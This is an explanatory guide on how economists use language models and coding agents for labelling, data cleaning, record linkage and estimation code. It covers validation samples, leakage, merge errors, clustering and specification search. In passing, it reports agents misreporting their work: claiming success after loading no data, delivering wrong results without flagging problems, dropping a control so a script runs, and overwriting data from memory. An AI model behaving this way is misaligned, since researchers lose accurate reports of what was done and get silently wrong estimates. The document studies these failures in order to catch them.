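The model labelled 98.5% of these postings correctly. But only 16 of the 26 it labelled remote (62%) were remote, as were 1.2% of the others. The bracket is the difference between these two shares, about 0.60, so random mistakes at this rate would shrink the estimated pay gap by 40%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when one category is rare, since a model that labelled every posting "not remote" would have been right 98.3% of the time.

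The actual loss was larger than the formula predicts. The true pay gap in this group was 0.42 log points, or about 52%. The formula predicts an estimate of 0.25, but the labels gave 0.14, mainly because the mistakes were not random. The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work near the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once further down. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs, so many of the best-paid remote jobs ended up in the "not remote" group.

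Over all 35,618 postings, the uncorrected coefficient was 0.086 and the corrected one 0.14. Researchers often check a model by reading a sample of the cases it flags and counting how many are right, but that check would have missed this error. It measures precision, which was very good here, since 86% of the apparent false alarms were remote jobs that the employer had failed to mark. Recall was poor, however, because the model missed 55% of remote jobs, and finding them required reading postings labelled "not remote". A larger model would probably miss fewer. Claude read the audited postings first, and Farahat made or reconciled every decision, so the corrected figure also depends partly on AI.

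*Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) cites evidence that even classifiers with error rates below 1% can bias an estimate substantially. Suppose 2% of jobs are remote, and a model finds them all but also mislabels 1% of the other jobs as remote. About a third of the jobs it labels remote are then on site.

Christensen and colleagues correct the estimate using only the model's two error rates, which can come from a separate dataset. This helps when no dataset contains both the truth and the outcome. For example, one study they describe inferred charitable donors' ethnicity from their names and could measure the error rate on North Carolina's voter rolls, which record ethnicity but not donations. The method assumes that mistakes are almost unrelated to the outcome, but in Farahat's data they were clearly related. When the truth can be read from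 the documents themselves, it is safer to have people label a sample from both groups and correct the estimate with the differences they find.

### Prediction, estimation and leakage

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, base their framework on the distinction between prediction and estimation. In a prediction problem, the researcher uses text to forecast an outcome, such as a share price from a headline. The model has to be tested on documents that were not in its training data, because a model trained on text about the outcome may reproduce it instead of predicting it. Ludwig and colleagues call this overlap between training and test documents "training leakage". In an estimation problem, the researcher measures something in the text, such as the topic of a bill, and studies how it relates to other variables. This requires a validation sample.

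They looked for leakage in 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. GPT-4o predicted from a short description whether each bill would pass the House, and was right 91.2% of the time. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always answering "no" would have been right 92.6% of the time. A second test gave better evidence of leakage. GPT-4o saw the first half of each description and had to complete it, and it reproduced 344 descriptions word for word. When instructed to ignore everything after the bill's date, it still reproduced 330. With financial headlines, the same instruction increased exact matches from 60 to 73 out of 10,000.

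Since instructions do not work, the researcher has to prevent leakage through the choice of model and documents. The researcher can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep unchanged, and test it only on documents published after its release. Another option is to use confidential records that never appeared online. How much leakage matters depends on the outcome being predicted, and the risk is greatest for famous national statistics. Medeiros reports in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Natural Language Processing* that GPT-4o could recall some past unemployment rates to a tenth of a point, which makes its "forecasts" of them worthless as evidence. Medeiros also describes a team that trained models only on text from before each date. These models predicted stock returns from news about as well as an ordinary model did, so leakage had probably added little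 there.

In estimation problems, the results can depend on the wording of the prompt. Ludwig and colleagues had five GPT models label headlines as good, bad or neutral news, with nine prompts each, and regressed share returns on the labels. The coefficients varied in size, statistical significance and even sign. Without a validation sample, the researcher can't tell which prompt's results to trust, and could try prompts until one gives the desired answer.

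The correction for a regression works like the one for a share. Suppose the model labels 15% of Democrats' bills and 9% of Republicans' bills as health bills, a gap of 6 points. In the validation sample, it overcounts health bills by 3 points for Democrats and 1 point for Republicans. The errors account for 2 points of the gap, so the corrected gap is 4 points. In general, the researcher regresses the model's label on the explanatory variables in the main sample, regresses the error (model label minus human label) on the same variables in the validation sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. The formula in the December 2025 version of the paper has a plus sign where the derivation requires a minus.

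Congressional bills are a good test because trained people have already labelled all of them by topic. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250 of them. Uncorrected estimates from the models' labels were often badly biased. Estimates corrected with the 250 human labels were close to the truth for every model and prompt, and more precise than estimates from those human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels. The models were small or are now old, so a current one would probably need less correction, but measuring how much less requires a validation sample.

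### Labelling a validation sample

Some projects need more than 125 to 250 labels. In Farahat's group of postings with few remote jobs, a random sample of 250 would contain about four that were actually remote, too few to learn anything about the ones the model missed. When a category is rare, the researcher should draw extra documents from the parts of the collection where the model is likely to miss cases, then weight the results to represent the full collection.

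People labeling documents should not see the model's answers, because they may be inclined to agree with them. Farahat suggests hiding the outcome as well. A reader who could see the salaries seemed more willing to call well-paid jobs remote, although the evidence was not conclusive. Two people should label each document independently, which also shows how clear the categories are. If they agree on only 88% of documents, as in an example from Medeiros, nobody can show that a model is more accurate than that. Ferrara adds that researchers who use human labels to choose between prompts need to set some aside for measuring final accuracy. Otherwise the chosen prompt will look better than it is, because it was selected for doing well on those same documents. Labels that have been online for years are also a weak test, since the model may have seen them in training.

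Some concepts may have no correct label. Medeiros argues that nobody can supply the true value of a central banker's "hawkishness" or a newspaper's "uncertainty", and prefers methods that estimate the hidden concept and the regression together, which requires assuming a model of the labelling errors. For projects without human labels, *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes splitting the input text into independent parts, getting a separate measure from each, and using the measures to correct one another. Ludwig and colleagues are sceptical of modelling the errors or relying on repeated measures, because language models' errors tend to be correlated across prompts, and even across models trained on much the same text. They suspect that many researchers who say no true label exists could write down a labelling rule they would trust, but do not want to do the reading. They are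 surely right about topics like health policy or remote work, though hawkishness is a less clear case. Trying to get two people to agree on labels for 50 documents would take an afternoon and show whether there is a shared concept to measure.

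## Cleaning and merging raw data

Raw data files usually need a lot of work before anyone can run a regression. Columns have the wrong type, odd codes stand for missing answers, categories change between years, and the variables of interest are in separate files. Agents quickly write the code to handle all this. Their mistakes are either loud failures, where the code stops or a result is missing, or silent failures, where the code runs but returns a wrong value.

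Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that an agent removes almost all loud failures but only about half of the silent ones. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no problem. Cleaning is especially prone to silent failures because almost any script produces a tidy table, so each step needs its own test.

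### Reading files, types and units

Agents are good at working out how a file is formatted. In *Large Datasets and Structured Databases*, Goldsmith-Pinkham had an agent combine 18 yearly files of US mortgage applications. The documentation suggested that vertical bars separated the columns in the newer files, but the agent saw commas in the first header row and changed the import settings.

Wrong column types cause errors that are harder to notice. The official code for Los Angeles County is 06037. If the software reads it as a number, it becomes 6037 and no longer matches "06037" in another file. Seven states, including California, have codes that start with zero, and a later merge could drop all of their counties. An agent rarely checks whether a column of digits is a quantity or a label, so the instructions should list the identifiers that must stay as text.

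A variable's units can change from one year to the next while its meaning stays the same. The public mortgage files give loan amounts in thousands of dollars up to 2017 and in dollars from 2018, so a script that stacks the years without converting the units makes the later loans look a thousand times larger. A table with the minimum, median and maximum of every variable in every year would reveal the jump.

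### Missing values

Many surveys record a missing answer as a number such as 999. An agent that has the codebook will normally convert these codes to blanks. Without it, the agent has to guess, and a wrong guess can ruin an average. Suppose 2% of hourly wages are missing but coded 999, and the rest average $25:

0.98 × $25 + 0.02 × $999 = $24.50 + $19.98 = $44.48

The error can also create false differences between groups. If men and women who answered both average $25 an hour, but 2% of men's wages and 1% of women's are missing, the mean becomes $44.48 for men and $34.74 for women. The data then show a false pay gap of $9.74 an hour.

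The maximum and most frequent values of each variable usually reveal numeric codes for missing data, such as 999, since real wages do not cluster at exactly $999. An agent could also mistake a real value for a missing-data code, because $999 can be a real weekly wage. It may also fill blanks with zeros or averages, and a count of missing values before and after the step will show this.

Survey values can be missing for different reasons. *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia* (2026) distinguishes variables that a survey never included from questions that were not asked of a particular woman or did not apply to her. If an agent records every kind of missing value as the same blank, nobody can later tell a refusal from a question that did not apply.

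Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested whether models notice data problems that nobody mentions. They added missing values, placeholder codes, outliers, inconsistent formats or contradictions to up to 10% of the rows in 53 clean tables. Each table came with a question, such as the average taxi fare per mile. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could run code, answered every question correctly on the clean tables, but its score fell by 59% on the damaged ones. Newer models should notice more, but a high score on clean tables is still no evidence that a model can clean data.

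### Duplicates

An agent may delete identical rows without asking. This is right when an interviewer called the same restaurant twice, but it removes a real sale when a shop sold two identical items on one day. The researcher therefore has to state what one row represents, for example one restaurant in one survey wave. The agent can then check whether any combination of the identifying columns, here restaurant and wave, appears more than once.

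Data can be double counted even when no rows are repeated. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) reports that models often sum all the rows in population files that list males, females and the total separately, which counts everybody twice. Comparing the sum with a published population figure reveals the error.

### Outliers and the repair of wrong values

As in the New Jersey survey, an extreme value may be an error or a real event, so an agent should list such values and ask the researcher about them. Recent tests give good reasons to be wary of letting the agent change them itself.

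Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, planted about 30 errors and five unusual but valid values in each of three files of German credit records, health records and radiation measurements. The study scored seven set-ups by F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either one is low. Ordinary rule-based checks, with no language model, did best at 0.56. The best set-up with a model reached 0.42, and a model that saw only the column descriptions and a few sample rows scored 0.01. Hardly any set-up proposed the right replacement value. The model was small (gpt-oss-20b), so a leading model would probably do better, but the rule-based checks also ran in under a tenth of a second. It makes sense to have the agent write such checks and run them on every row instead of reading the data for oddities.

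Models also repair data partly from memory. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took public tables with known errors and replaced the real names with invented ones. In a table of hospitals, some letters had been overwritten with an "x". DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired names and locations with an F1 of 0.88 when the hospitals were real and 0.16 when their names were meaningless syllables. With the invented names, it still found most of the damaged cells (F1 0.73) but rarely restored the correct text.

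A model can also overwrite correct data with facts it has memorized. Yang and colleagues changed the directors in a table of well-known films and asked models to clean it. With an ordinary prompt, the commercial models changed 68% to 100% of these entries back to the real directors. When told to rely on the table, they still changed up to 40%. A model could similarly replace a company's 2009 headquarters in an economic dataset with its present address. The commercial models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning and edited cells directly, so an agent that writes code may make fewer of these errors.

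Few published tests of cleaning use economic data. Yang and colleagues' tables cover hospitals, films, beers and medical articles, and Fadlallah's credit file is the closest to economics. Models probably have even less information about small firms and survey respondents than about hospitals, so the results with invented names may be the better guide for economists. The answer keys also have flaws. For example, in the table of medical articles, a correct journal number received no credit because a spreadsheet had garbled the entry in the key.

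### Harmonising variables across years

The questions, codes and identifiers in long-running datasets change over time. In a few minutes, an agent can read two codebooks and draft a crosswalk, a table that translates old codes into new ones. But the agent may also match categories that do not correspond.

In the mortgage project, a couple of yearly files used loan-purpose codes 31 and 32 where the agent expected 2 and 3, which affected about 28 million rows. The agent reported this and asked what to do. In the regulator's current codebook, 31 and 32 are both kinds of refinancing, while 2 means home improvement. If a script had instead changed 31 to 2, it would have recorded millions of refinanced mortgages as home improvement loans.

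Lenders' identifiers also changed in 2018. The agent found a separate file that linked the new identifiers to the old ones, but some lenders matched poorly that year. As a result, the measured market share of online lenders dips slightly in 2018, which doesn't reflect a change in the market. To find such artefacts, the researcher should plot each variable's average, category shares and number of missing values by year, and treat any jump in the year of a format change as a possible artefact until someone has explained it.

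### Merging two files

A merge joins two files on a shared identifier, the key. Suppose one file gives employment in 3,000 counties and another gives their housing costs. The researcher expects a one-to-one merge, with one row per county. But 100 counties appear twice in the second file, and the software pairs each of them with both of its rows:

2,900 + 100 × 2 = 3,100 rows

Those 100 counties now count twice in every average and regression. The effect depends on which counties they are. If they are the largest counties and hold 40% of all jobs, total employment comes out 40% too high, and comparing it with the national figure would reveal the error. The average unemployment rate across counties might hardly change, so a check of that average could miss the error.

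Counting rows catches this mistake, but it can miss two mistakes that cancel out. Suppose the second file also lacks 100 other counties, and the script keeps only counties that appear in both files. The merged file then has 2,800 counties once and 100 twice, which still makes 3,000 rows. So the researcher also needs to know whether the key is unique in each file and how many rows in each file had no match. Listing the unmatched rows by state helps too, because if every county in California is on the list, the county codes have probably lost their leading zero.

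Software can catch some merge errors. Stata's `merge 1:1` command stops if the key repeats in either file. In Python's pandas library, the script has to request this check with `validate="one_to_one"`, and an agent may leave it out. With the option, a repeated key raises an error that the agent can then fix, instead of passing unnoticed.

Yan and colleagues measured how much such checks help. In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it merged them without a key and got all 25 combinations. In another, the merge lost a year of data. Their system rejects a merge without a key, or a filter for "United States" if the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". Across 1,054 tasks, it produced 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for the agent without these checks. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, while errors in choosing the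 data or the scope of the analysis fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can check whether a merge multiplied the rows, but it usually can't check whether those rows are the right ones for the question.

### Linking records without a common identifier

Sometimes the files share no key, so the researcher has to link people or companies by name and other details. The standard method compares two records field by field and adds up the evidence that they match. It relies on spelling, which can mislead. On a common similarity scale, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50.

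Language models can use what they know about names and companies. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, introduces EnsembleLink, which retrieves a short list of candidates for each record and then ranks them by both meaning and spelling. The study compares it with Splink, a free program for the standard method, and with fuzzylink, which has GPT-5.2 label some pairs and learns from those labels. These are the F1 scores in percent:

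| Task | Splink | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who had moved house | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Companies | 81.1 | 87.6 | 94.9 |
| Products in two shops' tables | 36.6 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| 1940 census occupations to standard titles | 26.2 | 53.9 | 65.9 |

For clean administrative records, the older method is just as good and easier to explain. Language models help most with companies, products and occupations, which economists often link. The fuzzylink scores come from runs in which GPT-5.2 labelled pairs from the test data. That makes the comparison a little unfair, but a researcher with one dataset to link would use the program the same way.

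A method can have a good F1 score and still link records that have no true match. Among products with no true match in the other table, EnsembleLink linked 73% and fuzzylink linked 3%. An agent told to "match the companies" has to choose how similar two records must be to count as a match, and may just keep the best candidate for each record. To test the result, people should check a random sample of both linked and unlinked records. They can also add records they know have no match and count how many get linked.

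Linking mistakes carry over into the estimates. Suppose a father's income affects his son's with a true coefficient of 0.5, and 20% of the links join a son to a random stranger. The estimate shrinks to about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and society looks more mobile than it is. Missing links also distort the estimates if they are concentrated in one group, such as women who changed their surname at marriage. In a simulation, Dasanaike replaced half of the surnames in a set of voter records, and fastLink, another widely used program, linked none of the altered records even though every other field was available.

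### From scattered files to a documented database

Many economists keep a folder of intermediate files whose names only they understand. A database holds the same data in linked tables and can enforce rules, such as rejecting a second row for the same county and year. Building one used to take a data engineer's skills. Goldsmith-Pinkham's agent tested its code on two years of mortgage files, then turned all 70 gigabytes into a database of 291 million rows.

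A metadata table in the database gives each column's meaning, allowed values and years of coverage. A co-author, or an agent in a new session, can find out that `action_taken = 3` means a denied application without opening the raw files. But the agent downloaded some small files with one-off commands and saved no script for them, so nobody could rebuild the whole database from the project's code.

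An agent's report that a database is finished is weak evidence that it is. In *Schemas That Hold*, Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues (2026) asked a general-purpose coding agent to load each of five biomedical datasets into a database five times. In one run, the agent reported success after loading nothing. It preserved every value it did load, but only 17 of the 25 databases enforced unique keys and links between tables. The other eight would not block duplicates added later.

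In their alternative, models only propose a structure. Ordinary code tests each proposal against the files, a person approves it, and the system quarantines any row that does not fit and records why. Ten of the 25 first proposals failed a test. The system repaired nine itself, and a one-line instruction from a reviewer fixed the tenth. After every step, the number of loaded and quarantined rows had to equal the number of rows in the source. A run cost between $0.18 and $0.54, about the same as the unrestricted agent. The data were biomedical, but the same check on row counts works for any folder of files.

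### The change log and the list of open cases

Besides leaving the raw files untouched, the agent should print the number of rows before and after every step, with a reason for any difference. It should also keep a change log. For a wage survey, the log might look like this:

| Row | Variable | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1482 | Hourly wage | 999 | Missing | Codebook: 999 means refused |
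| 2077 | County | 6037 | 06037 | Restored leading zero |
| 3310 | Hourly wage | 2,150 | Unchanged | Could be cents or monthly pay: ask |

For a rule that affects millions of rows, the log needs only one line with the rule and the number of changes. A log that the agent writes from memory may be incomplete, so a short script should compare the raw and cleaned files cell by cell. The log should account for every difference.

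Harvard Physics advises laboratories to have the agent sort its cleaning plan into three groups before it runs any code. The agent may standardise things like date formats on its own. It may also infer things, such as a unit that changed partway through a study, if it logs the inference. Anything ambiguous, like row 3310 above, goes on a list for the researcher.

The last step is to compare the data with published totals. *The Core Workflow*, part of a guide for research assistants, has the user check a few annual unemployment rates against the official series. Exact figures are a better test than general plausibility. The largest counties in the mortgage database were the expected ones, but they would have been the same if 2% of the loans had appeared twice.

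### Cleaning choices that are research decisions

Cleaning steps that look routine, such as dropping outliers or closed restaurants, can change who is in a study or what it measures. Replacing a wage of 999 with a blank corrects an error and brings the average back to $25 among people who answered. But if the 2% who refused earn $100 an hour, the average for all workers is $26.50. Dropping them, estimating their wages from other information, or limiting the study to people who answered are all defensible, but each answers a slightly different question. Linking records can also change who is in a study, since the people a program links may not include many married women. Classification can change what a study measures. Goldsmith-Pinkham's agent could label lenders by name, but the resulting graph depends on whether a mortgage company without bank branches counts as "fintech".

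Researchers disagree about such choices even when they start from the same data. *Forking paths in financial economics* (Coqueret, 2024) cites five studies in which independent researchers received the same task, reached very different conclusions and differed even on the sample size. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (Liu, Althoff and Heer, 2019) draws on interviews with the researchers behind nine published studies and finds consequential, sometimes arbitrary decisions in data preparation as well as in modelling.

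The researcher should state these choices in the paper as well as in the agent's instructions, because only about 30% of the replication packages that researchers have studied include both the raw data and the cleaning code.

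## Writing and running estimation code

Once the data are clean and the researcher has chosen a specification, an agent can write the code that produces the estimates. Economists mostly use Stata, Python or R. A regression may take only one line of code, but the estimates depend on settings such as the controls, the comparison group and the type of standard error. If the agent gets one of these wrong, the software will usually still report results.

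### A test on 40 coding tasks

The most useful evidence comes from Galiani and colleagues, who gave six major models 40 statistical and econometric tasks in Stata, R and Python. Some prompts contained only the task, while others also included an example of related code. In the simplest setup, a chatbot only wrote a script. In the most advanced, an agent could run its script, revise it and decide when it was finished.

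The chatbot succeeded 84% of the time and the agent 97%. Most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script. The code example and the programming language mattered less for the agent than for the chatbot, and so did the choice among the six models. A researcher who uses an agent can therefore choose the language they read best, which makes the code easier to check.

An agent's runs cost 3.4 times as much as a chatbot's. Each additional correct answer cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model. If a researcher's time is worth $60 an hour, even $1.13 is worth only about a minute of it.

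Out of 100 tasks, then, the chatbot fails at 16 and the agent at 3. Since the agent removes almost all loud failures and about half of the silent ones, the split must be roughly this:

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84 | 97 |
| Loud failures | about 10 | almost 0 |
| Silent failures | about 6 | about 3 |

About 7% of the chatbot's complete results are wrong (6 of every 90), compared with about 3% of the agent's. The agent cuts total failures by four-fifths, but it cuts the risk that a finished table is wrong by only a little more than half.

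### Why running the code finds only some errors

As in the fast-food example, an agent repairs only the problems that show up in a script's output. A misspelled variable name stops the script, but a script that uses the wrong variable still runs, because the software has no information about which variable the researcher wanted.

Models struggle to repair wrong results even when told the results are wrong. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra et al., 2026) gave models one chance to repair each of 141 failed analyses. If the script had crashed, the model received the error message. If it had run without getting anything right, the model was told only that its results were outside the accepted range, a warning it would not get in a real project. The repair produced at least one correct result for 22.9% of the scripts that had crashed, but for only 7.1% of those that had run.

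A repair can also stop the error messages but leave the script producing wrong results. Suppose a regression stops because the column for years of experience contains text. The agent should convert the column to numbers, but it could also make the script run by dropping experience from the regression. Zhang and colleagues asked models to declare such changes. In 20 cases, a repair raised the number of correct results from zero to at least one, and in 7 of these the model stated that its new script departed from the design it had committed to.

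### Wrong results from code that runs

Losing a control can change an estimate a lot. Suppose a training course raises wages by $1 an hour, each year of experience adds $0.50, and people who took the course have four more years of experience than people who did not. A regression with both variables gives the correct effect of $1. Without experience, the regression attributes the whole difference to the course:

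$1 + 4 × $0.50 = $3

Other differences are too small to look suspicious. *Can AI Master Econometrics?* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on how smoking during pregnancy affects birth weight. One regression adjusts for each mother's estimated probability of smoking and finds a reduction of 207.7 grams. Another also controls for the mothers' characteristics and finds 213.0 grams. Either number looks reasonable alone, so a reader can only tell which regression the agent ran by checking the script.

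A software default could change the result of the New Jersey study. Card and Krueger's regression includes a constant, which captures the change in Pennsylvania. The basic regression command in statsmodels, a popular Python library, leaves out the constant unless the script adds one. Without a constant or controls, the coefficient for New Jersey is the state's own average change rather than its change relative to Pennsylvania. The script would report a gain of 0.59 workers per restaurant instead of 2.75.

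An estimate can also be right while its standard error is badly wrong. Suppose 20 states raise their minimum wage and 20 do not, and the data have one row for each of 50 counties per state. Counties in the same state share its economy, so these 2,000 rows contain less information than 2,000 unrelated counties would. Researchers account for this by clustering the standard errors by state, which allows counties in the same state to have related errors. If the agent clusters by county instead, the software treats every county as independent. The standard error should then be larger by a factor of about

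√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = √(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4

where m is the number of counties per state and ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of employment in two counties of the same state, here 0.1. With the wrong clustering, an estimated job loss of 2% might have a standard error of 0.8 and a t statistic of 2.5, which looks significant. The correct standard error is 1.9 and the t statistic is about 1, so the data provide little evidence of any effect.

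Defaults can also determine the comparison group. When states adopt a law in different years, some estimators compare early adopters only with states that never adopt it, while others also use states that have not adopted it yet. Suppose that between 2014 and 2016, employment falls by 1% in states that adopted the law in 2015, grows by 3% in states that never adopt it, and grows by 1% in states that adopt it in 2018. The first comparison gives an effect of −1 − 3 = −4 percentage points. If there are as many never-adopting states as 2018 adopters, average growth in the second comparison group is 2%, and the effect is −1 − 2 = −3 percentage points. Both estimates are defensible, but if an agent leaves this option unset, the software package's default determines which one it reports.

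Translating a script into another language can change the statistical defaults it relies on. *Fisher-R1* (2026), a project that trains agents to test hypotheses, uses R partly because Python's statistical libraries often have different defaults for robust standard errors and degrees-of-freedom corrections. One common correction multiplies the standard error by √(n/(n − k)), where n is the number of rows and k is the number of coefficients. With 10 coefficients, this increases the standard error by 12% in a dataset of 50 rows and by 0.1% in one of 5,000.

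### How often code that runs is wrong

Zhang and colleagues had seven models write R code for 100 simulated datasets, with one attempt each and no chance to run it. Of the 426 scripts that ran, 66 (15.5%) failed the test, 40 because the estimate differed from the reference by more than half and 26 because the script gave no usable estimate. Galiani and colleagues would call those 26 loud failures, because a result is missing. The other 40 were silent failures, or one in ten of the 400 reported estimates. The models are now old, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was wrong in 6 of the 94 cases where its code ran. But the test was also lenient, and requiring estimates to be within 10% of the reference would have failed 27.2% of the scripts that ran.

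A second test suggests that agents calculate standard errors more accurately when told how, which can take as little as a one-line instruction to cluster by state. Models read a description of a real study, chose a design and wrote code to apply it to simulated data, without ready-made statistical packages. They got the estimate right in 21.1% of cases, and both the estimate and its standard error right in 15.0%, so about 29% of correct estimates had a wrong standard error. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the design and specified how to calculate the standard errors, the two figures rose to 53.6% and 51.5%, so only about 4% of correct estimates had a wrong standard error. The instructions also covered other details, which may explain part of the improvement.

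Correct code can still produce a misleading p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect). Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, point out that this can happen if the agent chose the analysis after seeing the data.

### How errors add up over a project

A paper involves many coding tasks. Suppose there are 20 and that errors are independent, meaning that failing at one task makes failure at another neither more nor less likely. The probability of getting all 20 right is then

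- agent: 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54, or 54%
- chatbot: 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

Even with the agent, nearly half of all projects would contain an error. The comparison understates the chatbot's performance, however, because researchers notice when a script stops and get it fixed. If they fix all of these failures correctly, only silent errors remain, and with the rough split above, the chatbot's chance of an error-free project is 0.94²⁰, or 29%.

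Errors in real projects are unlikely to be independent. If an agent misreads the codebook, it may repeat the mistake in every regression. Suppose an agent gets 99% of tasks right in nine projects out of ten, but only 79% in the tenth, where the data are unusual. Its average is still 97%, but the chance that all 20 tasks are right is now

0.9 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.74

Fewer projects contain errors, but the difficult ones contain about four each. Robustness checks may not reveal these errors, because the checks can contain the same mistake as the main estimate and so produce similar results.

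An average success rate can hide failures that are concentrated in a few tasks. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, groups its results by task because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. With 40 tasks, a success rate of about 97% could mean that every task fails occasionally, or that one task always fails and the others almost never do. In the second case, a researcher who needed that task would get a wrong result every time.

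Different models can also make the same mistake, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an estimate is right than it seems. In an early test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model were given a regression discontinuity task, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Both returned an estimate of 5.075, when the reference value was 1.428. Both scripts had discarded so much data that only about 21 observations effectively counted.

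### Agents with prewritten econometric tools

Some developers reduce these errors by giving the model tested functions, so it does not have to write each estimator itself. Chen and colleagues built an early example, the Econometrics AI Agent, around GPT-4o. The model plans the analysis, picks a function from a library, and fills in the variables and options. The library covers ordinary and panel regressions, difference-in-differences, regression discontinuity and a few other methods, and includes a short manual for each function.

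They compared this agent with a general data-analysis agent and with GPT-4o writing code in a single attempt. The tasks were 18 exercises from a doctoral course and 45 analyses from published papers. A replication counted as exact if the coefficient, standard error and p-value were all within 1% of the reference:

| | Coursework: code ran | Coursework: exact | Papers: code ran | Papers: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
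| GPT-4o, Python | 36% | 12% | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, Stata | 23% | 10% | 39% | 18% |
| General agent | 99% | 29% | 93% | 15% |
| Agent with tools | 98% | 52% | 93% | 27% |

The tools helped most when a task closely matched one of the functions. In the coursework on regression discontinuity, the agent with tools came within 5% of the right coefficient and standard error 83% of the time, while the general agent never did. On the published papers, the two agents did almost equally well by this looser standard, at 38% and 36%.

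In Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent's code ran for 93% of the paper tasks but usually gave a wrong answer. The compiler, the software that runs the code, missed errors they had expected it to catch. Even a tested function returns the wrong number if the agent gives it the wrong sample or controls. Some of the wrong answers may also reflect instructions that left out details of the original analysis.

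General models have improved so much since then that they need such libraries less. The chatbots in Galiani and colleagues' study got 84% of their tasks right in 2026, while GPT-4o's code in the earlier study often did not run. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them does not show exactly how much the models improved.

Tools still help recent models, however. *DARE* (2026) gave agents a tool for looking up suitable R packages and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. With the tool, incorrect runs fell from 682 to 378 out of 1,000. It corrected 333 runs, so about 29 others went from right to wrong. Wrong numerical results fell from 358 to 209 but remained the most common failure.

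Other systems let a language model coordinate the work while fixed code does the calculations. In *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), a language model directs tasks to separate modules, and version-controlled code prepares the data and computes every estimate. Running the same version again on the same inputs gives identical numbers. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025) applies the same idea to macroeconomic models. Its system derives the code from the macroeconomic model's equations, so the language model never writes that code freehand.

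Fixed code works well for running one analysis on hundreds of datasets, because people can test it once and reuse it. But a bug in it affects every dataset in the same way. For a single study with unusual data, a general agent is more practical, since the researcher would otherwise have to write and test a new tool for one use.

### Structural models and slow computation

Estimating a structural model takes more than a one-line regression. The model uses equations to describe how people or firms make decisions, and the researcher looks for the parameter values that make its predictions match the data, which can mean solving the model thousands of times. An agent improves its code by running it and looking at the results, so it can't make much progress if every run takes days.

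Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *AI for Structural Estimation*, reduce the time needed to estimate a model from days to minutes. They treat the parameters and market prices as extra inputs to the model, which lets them solve it once for a whole range of values. They then simulate data from the solution and train neural networks to predict the statistics they want to match, such as averages, for any set of parameters. This makes the search for the best parameters fast, because each guess requires only a prediction from the networks. On a model of how firms borrow and invest, they got a better fit in under 20 minutes than the traditional approach did in four days. The speed comes from the new method and hardware, but Duarte and Fonseca also built an agent that applies the method to other models described in plain language.

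Agents can also rebuild existing work quickly. Kinsella's *Five Thoughts on Agentic Research* reports that Codex replicated 18 months of work in about three hours. A forecasting exercise based on a standard growth model was also easy to rebuild, while a paper with historical and institutional arguments was the hardest. Researchers can compare the agent's results with earlier ones when the work is already published, but not when the model is new.

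A researcher might not notice that a program has estimated nothing. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), language models wrote programs for 100 simulated datasets. All 100 of Claude Opus 5.5's programs estimated parameters numerically, but only 72 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's did. The other 28 ran without that step, since none of the Sonnet programs counted as a failure. A simple check is to run the program again on a different sample. If the coefficients are exactly the same, they did not come from the data.

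## Choosing a specification without searching for a result

Even correct code can give a misleading result if someone chose the specification for the answer it gave. Specification search, or p-hacking, means trying many specifications and reporting the ones with the wanted result. Economists did this long before they had agents. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues examined initial submissions to a journal and found that test statistics already clustered around the threshold for significance, so the journal's selection can't fully explain the clustering. Agents make specification search easier because they can run dozens of regressions in minutes, when each one used to take up a researcher's time.

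### How a search produces false findings

Suppose a policy has no effect. A single test at the 5% level then gives a significant result 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A researcher who wants a particular sign, such as job losses, can use only half of these false results, which lowers the chance of finding one to 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. Specifications that use the same data are not independent, so the real risk is usually even lower. If all 20 are nearly identical, it stays close to 5%.

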